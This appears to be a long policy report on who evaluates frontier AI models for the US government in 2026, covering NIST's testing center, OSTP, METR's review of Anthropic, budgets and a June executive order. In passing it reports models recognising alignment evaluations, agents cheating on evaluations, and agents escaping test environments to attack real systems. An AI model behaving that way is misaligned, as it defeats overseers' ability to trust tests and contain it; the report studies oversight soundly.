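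Two models with very different overall scores can also pose nearly the same risk on a particular task. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 99 percent of the time, both are almost certain to succeed. If the hospital's computers are that easy to break into, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower score doesn't make an attack using it meaningfully less likely to succeed.

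Small samples also make results uncertain. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Scores can also change when a test is repeated. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in its own report but 24 percent in the joint assessment with UK AISI, and did not explain the change. Models may also recognize a test, which makes good behavior in it less reassuring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

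Officials sometimes claim more than the tests support. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The finding about agents was a good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent handle passwords, but it was not evidence about every foreign model, or about later Chinese ones such as GLM-5.2, which did well against publicly known attacks the following summer.

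CAISI's finding on price also became outdated. In 2025, it reported that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, but an adviser working from a year-old summary would have told the president that the American model was cheaper.

OSTP's director, Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The test results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are very weak evidence for such allegations, though The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that they lend support. A copy would probably trail the original, but so would a model that Moonshot had trained without distillation on fewer chips. Someone at OSTP should be able to tell Kratsios that before he cites the results.

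### What METR could see at Anthropic

Testing a finished model isn't enough to evaluate some risks, such as recursive self-improvement, which members of Congress asked Kratsios about. An outsider can't find out how much AI is speeding up a company's research without access to the company's internal information. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, tried to find this out at Anthropic in 2026.

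METR spent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

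Even with this access, the estimate was imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but readers have to take METR's word for a good deal. METR did keep the right to tell them when redactions affected its findings.

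Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in the public version of its August risk report as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An adviser who had only the public wording would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

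METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's time, or roughly $100,000 at OSTP's average cost per post. OSTP could afford that, but it would have more trouble finding people with METR's experience, and it could not make Anthropic share its files.

### Is it enough to ask good questions?

There is a good case that OSTP doesn't need to run any tests. No adviser can be a virologist, a hacker and a statistician. John Marburger's staff reviewed the Energy Department's case for Yucca Mountain without doing the geology themselves, and the president still got a set of options. Specialists can also grow too attached to their own methods, and an outsider who asks plain questions may notice what they have missed. A second testing team inside the White House would duplicate work that other agencies do better, and it would work very close to officials who have a policy to defend.

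A careful reader can find faults in a developer's evidence without running a test. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about its use of models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. In these reviews METR also considers whether the developer has provided enough information to support its claims, which an adviser could do with any company's report.

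But METR's reviewers distrusted the survey partly because METR had researched how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. They had also seen some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence through other projects. They asked good questions because they had done similar work, and a clever generalist would probably have missed some of those questions.

The least that OSTP could get by with is probably two full-time specialists. One should have built and run evaluations of frontier models within the past two years, and know enough statistics to tell a real difference from noise. The other should know how real cyberattacks work and have the clearances to discuss classified results. For biology, OSTP could call on a cleared scientist from another agency. Two people would fill 6 percent of its 33 posts and cost about $400,000 a year. They would need to be able to ask questions like these,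 and to understand the answers:

- Which version of the model did you test, and which safeguards had you turned off?
- Was its score still rising when you stopped?
- Could the developer have trained on your tasks?
- How far would the same attacker get with last year's models and a search engine?
- Who checked the grades, and how often did they disagree with the grader?
- Did you choose the tests before you saw any results?
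- What result would have convinced you that the model was too dangerous to release?
- What have you seen that you can't publish, and would it change my advice?

Following up on the answers takes more skill than reciting such a list. If the testers reply that they stopped after a million tokens, the adviser has to know that this is a reasonable budget for some programming tasks but only a hundredth of what UK AISI and CAISI allowed on The Last Ones.

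The specialists would sometimes want to run their own checks, such as repeating a suspicious test on a public model. OSTP's appropriation does not show whether any of the money pays for computing or laboratories. The money left after salaries could cover some rented computing, but not a laboratory.

OSTP would also depend on others to answer its questions about a model's risks. Anthropic showed METR its private risk report by agreement. To see the same kind of material, OSTP would need its own agreement, or help from an agency that has one or has the legal power to demand the material.

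## How does NIST's AI testing center compare with the office?

Five large AI developers have agreed to let NIST's AI testing center test their models, and OSTP would need similar agreements. The center's staff also regularly do work that OSTP's staff would be attempting for the first time. But the center has little more money than OSTP, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026. That June, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

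### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Joe Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal, and placed it inside NIST. The institute drafted safety guidelines for developers and worked with its British counterpart to test models before their release. In November 2024 it founded an international network of government testing bodies. The network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

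The institute's future looked doubtful when Donald Trump returned to office, and it had no part in an AI summit in Paris in early 2025. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials planned to change the name but keep largely the same responsibilities. By June they had dropped "safety" from the name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had promised a few days earlier that "we're not going to regulate it".

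Under its new mission, the center would serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

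These changes affected the center's daily work less than Lutnick's language suggested. The center kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted, although many people had expected it to move from safety to speeding up AI. The phrase "demonstrable risks" may matter more in the long run. It suits tests of whether a model can break into a network, but it suits dangers like recursive self-improvement less well, because nobody can fully demonstrate them until they are well under way.

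The testing center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration changed its term for AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, revised November 2026) explains that NASA, for example, was updating its communications for this reason. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the administration uses it for AI in general.

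The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The instruction to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on standards also now refers to "NIST staff" instead.

### How the center gets to test models

The center depends on developers for access to closed models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers from the center and from UK AISI access to their models over roughly a year, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack methods. The companies could then fix the problems. This is probably the best evidence that the center can find problems a developer's own testers missed.

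On May 5, 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A test before release gives the developer time to fix a flaw before criminals can use it. Tests after release can cover the product customers have, including any safeguards or tools the company added just before release. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its agreement would also cover assessing safeguards and reducing "large-scale public safety risks".

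All these agreements are voluntary. A company that disliked the center's findings could stop cooperating or hand over its models too late for a thorough test. The center doesn't need permission to test a model with open weights, which is one reason so much of its published work concerns Chinese models.

The center has a little indirect influence through government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations of AI that agencies may use through a shared platform called USAi. A developer that wants federal customers therefore has a reason to cooperate. The center has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analyzing data without taking possession of it. Such tools might eventually let outsiders check a company's evidence without seeing its trade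 secrets, which was a problem for METR at Anthropic.

The center is also supposed to develop evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and OSTP. These partners may have expertise that the center's own staff lack. The Energy Department's laboratories, for instance, employ nuclear weapons scientists. OSTP has no laboratory, but it can bring the agencies together and tell the testers which decisions the president faces.

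### Published methods

NIST's main work is measurement. It keeps the national standards for units such as the kilogram and the second, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and helps industries agree on how to test products. Its scientists are used to asking how far off a measurement might be, and the center has applied the same habit to AI.

One of its papers, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of AI tests. NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, as ExecutiveGov explained. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, for an accuracy of 90 percent on that set. If the 200 questions are a random sample of the larger population, the model's accuracy on that population could plausibly be from about 86 to 94 percent. A rival model that scored 88 percent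 might be just as good. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that can estimate this uncertainty more precisely by accounting for differences between questions, provided testers set up those statistical models correctly.

The center also published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments by March 31, 2026. Researchers at Princeton replied in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings on the reliability of AI agents, which they considered directly relevant. Outside experts can see how the center thinks tests should work and tell it where it is wrong, which nobody outside the White House can do with OSTP's private advice to the president.

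In November 2026 the center began to address how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which matters a good deal for the hospital example. Testers call this added ability "uplift." In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft guide by February 22, 2027. A simple way to measure uplift is to give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group finish the task.

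Small studies of this kind can easily mislead. If each group has 40 people, and 12 finish with the model compared with 8 without it, the apparent uplift is 10 percentage points. But the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the model may not have helped.

Other recent work covers agents that cheat on evaluations, monitoring of models after release, and preparation for incidents during model training or testing. The work on incidents is timely because agents escaped test environments and attacked real systems several times in 2026.

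NIST also works on AI outside the center. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which is for designing tests to suit particular uses of AI. Kratsios had told Congress in January that he wanted NIST to do more of this sort of work. In July, NIST also announced a program that will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

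### How many people work there?

No public staff count exists for the center, though ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it "tiny" and mentions departures. The administration wants about $16 million more for the center in fiscal year 2027 and expects the increase to support 34 new posts. That is about $470,000 a post, which presumably includes computing and contracts as well as pay. As a rough estimate, the center's present budget would support about 23 people at that rate. It could employ about 50 at OSTP's average cost of $200,000 each if it spent everything on staff, but this would leave no money for running tests.

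The center is therefore probably about the size of OSTP's own payroll of 33 posts, give or take a dozen or so. But the center's staff work on AI full time, while OSTP's staff have to cover everything from ocean policy to quantum computing.

The center's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives some idea of what its staff can do. Such work takes software engineers, security researchers and statisticians, and OSTP has not shown that it has any of them working on frontier models. The center's expertise in biology is harder to judge from the assessment, because the testers did not grade the biology answers for accuracy. They may run more demanding biology tests in private, and the center could ask biologists in NIST's laboratories for help.

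### The money

NIST is far larger than OSTP, but most of its budget goes to work unrelated to AI. The table's figures come from the House Science Committee's briefing paper for the July 2026 hearing, except the center's current budget, which is derived from the request.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | $7.965 million | $7.965 million |
| The testing center | about $11 million | $27 million |
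| NIST's work on AI, including the center | $56 million | $73 million |
| All of NIST | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million |

NIST's total for 2026 is unusually high because Congress added $663.2 million for one-time projects that its members chose, many of them construction. Without those projects, NIST received about $1,184 million, almost 150 times OSTP's budget. ABC News puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $1,184 million, about a fifth of NIST's AI money, and about an eighth of what Britain gives UK AISI.

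The administration would give the center more money while cutting the rest of NIST. Excluding the one-time projects, NIST's budget would fall by about 28 percent in 2027. More than half of the cut would come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that help small manufacturers. The account that pays for NIST's laboratories would lose about 14 percent, and funding for biotechnology would fall by a third, from $57 million to $38 million. Biotechnology would be an odd place to cut, because NIST is supposed to judge whether AI can help people make biological weapons, and the center would have fewer colleagues who could answer its biological questions.

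Of the $16 million increase for the center, $11 million is for evaluating American and foreign systems. The other $5 million is for researching frontier models and publishing evaluations of them, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Testers can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but people disagree about what American values require of a chatbot. If the center also has to grade models on American values, critics will find it easier to dismiss its other findings as political.

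Congress had not visibly acted on the request by the fall. *Gil on the Hill*, a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that in the spring appropriators from both parties were skeptical of the wider cuts. It said Congress might pass a continuing resolution to postpone the budget until after the November elections. Such resolutions usually hold spending near the previous year's level and prevent agencies from starting new work. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still gave the center's budget as $10 million, so the increase had probably not arrived.

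### Two directors in four months

The center's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him that month, announced the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and resigned in July. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that nobody gave a reason for his resignation.

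The Commerce Department made Arvind Raman acting director of the center, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He had become the head of NIST only three weeks earlier, on June 30. Raman is a mechanical engineer and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, so he should be able to follow an argument about measurement error. But he also has to run NIST, which has a billion-dollar budget, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

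OSTP has had steadier leadership, with Kratsios as director since March 2025. A permanent director would help the center most when a test result is unwelcome, because someone has to take it to the commerce secretary and stand by it. An acting director with another full-time job can do that, but may not have seen enough of the work to defend it well. Burns's dismissal could also make recruiting harder. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and they now have reason to wonder how long a government job would last.

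### The halt to published reports

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the government carried out Trump's June 2 order on AI security. That order directs security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

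The administration seems never to have publicly defended the pause. The White House did not answer specific questions when the Associated Press asked about the center in November.

Members of Congress in and outside the president's party objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on June 30. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) gives the full letter. Budd supported the new role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that, through its reports, the center had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models and helped outside researchers build better tests. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the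 Associated Press.

The center had not stopped publishing completely, however. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI six days later. NIST's list of the center's work shows that it later posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, and published the guidance on incidents and uplift in the fall. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

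All three models are Chinese. The center may have had permission to publish on foreign models throughout, or Budd's letter may have helped, since the GLM-5.2 report is dated eight days after it. The reports include scores for American models for comparison, but the center has not published a full report on any American frontier model since June, and most of its earlier reports under Trump were also about Chinese models. Much of what the pause kept from the public may be work the center would have started publishing under its May agreements.

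There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report that a model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks would show criminals which model to use. The developer also needs time to fix the problem, and companies may share less if they expect their failures to be made public. The center could address most of these concerns by waiting until the developer had fixed a flaw, then publishing the score and the method without the details of the attack. The assessment of Kimi K3 described how dangerous the model was and how the test differed from a real network, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

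Publishing only on foreign models also gives readers a lopsided picture. American hospitals are at least as likely to face attackers using American models, which are more capable and which criminals sometimes misuse despite the safeguards. Other governments will be less likely to believe the center about Chinese models if it says little about the weaknesses of American ones.

### Which is the more credible judge?

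The center is far more capable of running tests than OSTP. It has the access, tools and staff, and it has found flaws that developers missed. It is also better able to check tests that others have run. For example, its staff could dispute Z.ai's coding claims for GLM-5.2 with some authority because they had run the model themselves.

The center is also further from the president. OSTP's director works in the White House and helps make the administration's AI policy, so he has a personal stake in whether new findings suggest the policy is wrong. The center's scientists don't have to defend that policy, and because they publish their methods, outsiders can catch them if they distort the results.

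But this distance is smaller than it looks. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary wants American companies to sell more AI, and must promote American "dominance" of international standards. Nothing in the center's mission would stop a future secretary from firing its director over an unwelcome AI test, as a past secretary fired the director of NIST's predecessor over tests of a battery additive. Former officials also told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that a closer connection could bring the center more attention and money. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly in June that the administration had gutted agencies and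 was too open to outside interests for people to trust its oversight of AI.

The center can test a model if its developer agrees, but it has no power to set binding standards or delay a release, even after a bad result. The Associated Press compared it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet. OSTP cannot set binding standards or delay a release either, but its director can argue for a delay directly to the president.

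The center and OSTP are credible about different things. I would trust the center over OSTP on whether a model can break into a mock hospital network, and I would trust its published report more than a private summary. Turning the result into advice takes knowledge of politics, law and other agencies' plans, which OSTP is more likely to have. Neither can make up for the other's weaknesses. If political pressure leads the center to omit an awkward result, OSTP probably won't have anyone who can tell that it is missing.

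### Funding the center and fixing it in law

The simplest improvement would be to adopt the administration's own proposal to raise the center's budget to $27 million. This would probably more than double the staff and would pay for much more computing. The center would still have only about a third of UK AISI's funding, based on the Associated Press's comparison. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It has an interest in the outcome, since a government test can reassure its customers and might help prevent stricter rules. But its request makes it harder to argue that the industry would resist a stronger testing center.

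More money would not protect the center from a hostile secretary or president. Lutnick changed its name and mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and it was renamed in 2026, again without a vote. The center is as vulnerable as the White House science office was before Congress established OSTP by law.

Congress considered doing something similar for the center in 2024. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have authorized the AI Safety Institute, and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have set up a comparable center at NIST. Both passed in committee, but neither became law.

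A new law could give the center its own budget line and a director with a fixed term. It could also require the center to publish a summary of each major evaluation within, say, 90 days, and to tell the relevant congressional committees when it withholds one for security reasons. The summaries would omit classified material, but outsiders would at least know that a test had taken place. This rule would have made it much harder to impose the June pause quietly.

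Congress would find it harder to decide whether to make companies give the center access. Compulsory access would end the center's dependence on companies' goodwill and cover a developer that refused to sign an agreement. But companies now show the center their problems partly because it can't punish them, and they might become more guarded if it could. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring access only for the most capable models and leaving any penalties to a different agency.

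## Who judges frontier models for the US government in 2026, and what is the office's part?

Congress never passed the bills that would have put NIST's testing center into law, so the president decides who judges frontier models. In 2026 he gave much of the job to the security agencies. Under his June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be before it gets special treatment. The same order entitles OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, to give an opinion. News reports since then suggest that Kratsios has also helped run the testing center, which would matter far more than the role the order gives him.

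### What the order of June 2 says

Donald Trump nearly signed a different version of the executive order in May. Ferren's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* reports that he pulled it because of concerns that its 90-day review window would make American labs less competitive with China. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump settled on 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

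The signed version is Executive Order 14409. The table shows how Trump divided its main tasks, based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and is unrelated to the similarly named testing center.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
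|---|---|---|
| Defend civilian federal computers, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB, the national security adviser, the National Cyber Director |
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Build classified cyber benchmarks and design a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
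| Determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA, other Pentagon officials |
| Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | The attorney general | Nobody |

Law firms read the order the same way. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, for example, says that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead on benchmarks. The Treasury is a surprising choice for a technical task, but it deals with the banks, which have a lot to lose if hackers become more capable.

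The order is a little unclear about who decides whether a particular model is covered. It gives the NSA director the "determination", which in context seems to mean setting the threshold for coverage. It doesn't separately assign the job of comparing each new model with that threshold. The NSA will probably do this too, since both the tests and the threshold are classified.

The lead agencies must consult both Kratsios and NIST's experts when designing the benchmarks (third row of the table), but the NSA director must consult Kratsios but not NIST on the threshold (fourth row). This is odd, because NIST's testing center has people who have built cyber benchmarks, and OSTP has not shown that it has any. To contribute usefully, Kratsios would need at least one specialist with the clearances to read the NSA's results and enough experience to challenge them.

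Both times, Trump named Kratsios as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and the order doesn't mention OSTP. If the president gave that title to somebody else, that person would have the right to be consulted, and OSTP would have no part. The title also makes Kratsios's advice harder for Congress to obtain, since he would be giving it as a presidential aide rather than as OSTP's director.

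### How early access works

A developer can first ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. One partner might be a company that protects hospital networks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals gain access to the model.

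The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which comes before the public release, although many summaries describe the period simply as 30 days before release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on March 1 and to everyone else on April 1, the government could have it from January 30, two months before the public. That is enough time for a serious evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI completed their assessment of Kimi K3 when its weights were due within days, although they ran only part of their usual tests.

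Thirty days is a maximum, however, and a developer could offer a week or no access at all, because the order rules out using this process as a mandatory license. The government's access also depends on a planned release. If a company uses a powerful model only for its own research, the framework's timetable doesn't provide for government testing, though the company can still request it.

### Risks the order leaves out

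The benchmarks cover only "advanced cyber capabilities." A model could give a novice excellent help with a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold because it was mediocre at hacking. The benchmarks also omit chemical and nuclear weapons, risks from a model's own behavior (such as deceiving its users or escaping from a test environment), and the recursive self-improvement that members of Congress raised with Kratsios.

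Starting with hacking is defensible, because it is easier to test than biology and AI models were already good at it by June. But the omission of biological and chemical risks leaves the center at NIST to cover them under its own voluntary agreements, with a small budget and without the attention that a presidential order brings.

The split may also confuse companies. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former senior policy adviser at OSTP, pointed out that cyber evaluations were originally part of the center's job, and warned in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that a developer might now be unsure which agency to deal with on which issue. One model can be dangerous in both ways, and its developer would then have to arrange two sets of tests, with different agencies and different secrecy rules.

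OSTP has settled disputes between agencies for decades. It could agree a single timetable with the NSA and NIST so that a company has to hand over its model only once, and doing so would require very little knowledge of AI.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using export controls, its rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

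The Lawfare article argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. That seems right about the incentives, since a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will think hard before turning down a voluntary test. In June, though, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, had described an administration with little appetite for regulating the industry. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an administration that dislikes general rules may still intervene in individual cases.

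Commerce did not break the June order. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but he also left every department's existing legal powers in place, including the export controls Commerce had before June 2.

Forcing a company to withdraw a model requires a judgment about how dangerous it is. The testing center was the obvious place to get one, since it is part of the Commerce Department and Anthropic had given it access to models before. It isn't clear whether Commerce relied on the center, on the NSA, or on something Anthropic had disclosed. It also isn't clear whether anyone asked Kratsios. OSTP had no formal role, because export controls are a legal power of the Commerce Department.

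An independent adviser would have been useful in this case. Someone had to ask whether the models were much more dangerous than those already on the market, whether a narrower restriction would have been enough, and what evidence would justify letting them return. If anyone did ask, the public has not seen the answers. The models came back after less than three weeks, so either Anthropic fixed something quickly or officials changed their minds about the danger. Outsiders would judge the government's competence very differently depending on which happened.

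### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had finalized the framework in August but had still not published it. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

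Some of this secrecy is justified. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and published test tasks might give attackers ideas. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. Companies outside the small group that already deals with the government need to know whom to call, how officials will protect their trade secrets, and how long a review takes. Congress needs to know whether the voluntary framework is voluntary in practice.

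If the security agencies followed the order, they supplied the technical judgment for the framework. The order required them to consult Kratsios, among others, and this is his best-documented part in judging frontier models. Outsiders cannot tell whether he changed anything without the text or a record of the discussions.

In practice, the reviews may also have moved away from the order. Unnamed sources told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews and has already carried them out on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If so, companies would deal mostly with Commerce, which the May draft had left out of the consultations. That makes sense, because its testing center had the staff, the tools and the signed agreements. The NSA could still decide whether a model is covered while the center does much of the testing.

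### The task force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Accounts differ on who leads it with him. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while Curi describes Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, as a co-chair. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. It isn't clear whether Kratsios is a member.

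The group has 120 days, which would end about the beginning of February 2027. Its members will have to settle a dispute inside the administration. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on technology, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon worried that oversight would slow development or reduce competition.

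Clayton is a lawyer and Kupor is a former Silicon Valley investor. Neither is a technical expert, so their advice will depend on whom they listen to. Kupor told Curi that he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, that he expected Clayton to follow the intelligence agencies closely, and that the group would stay in touch with AI companies. Curi does not mention OSTP or NIST in describing these plans. The intelligence agencies are good at finding out what foreign governments and criminals are doing, but they have less reason to study how a chatbot behaves with ordinary users.

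Kupor argued against writing detailed rules now because officials would be assuming that today's knowledge will stay true. His concern about the pace of change is reasonable, but it also applies to the government's evaluations, and it isn't a reason to delay testing.

In the meantime, the administration is relying heavily on companies to monitor themselves. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards will keep executives honest, because misleading investors can break securities law.

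Such reports could help, but securities law protects investors, who may profit from a model that helps criminals. Under self-policing, the government's own experts run fewer tests and read more reports from companies and auditors. A couple of well-chosen specialists at OSTP could do that work.

### PCAST's report on risks

In November, the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST, his council of outside advisers. OSTP's part is clearer in this step than in any other since June, because Kratsios co-chairs the council and OSTP's staff support it.

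The technical judgment will come from the members, nearly all of them technology executives, and from anyone they choose to consult. A frank report from them would be worth reading, but if they concluded that the risks were manageable, they would persuade few people who did not already agree.

Kratsios could improve the report a good deal. PCAST's founding order, published in the Federal Register, leaves room for him to put a few experienced evaluators from universities and nonprofits in a technical group, seek security clearances for them, and ask the NSA and the testing center for their test results. The group could then report which of the members' claims the tests support.

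A second assignment came with the September 29 order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The deadline was November 28.

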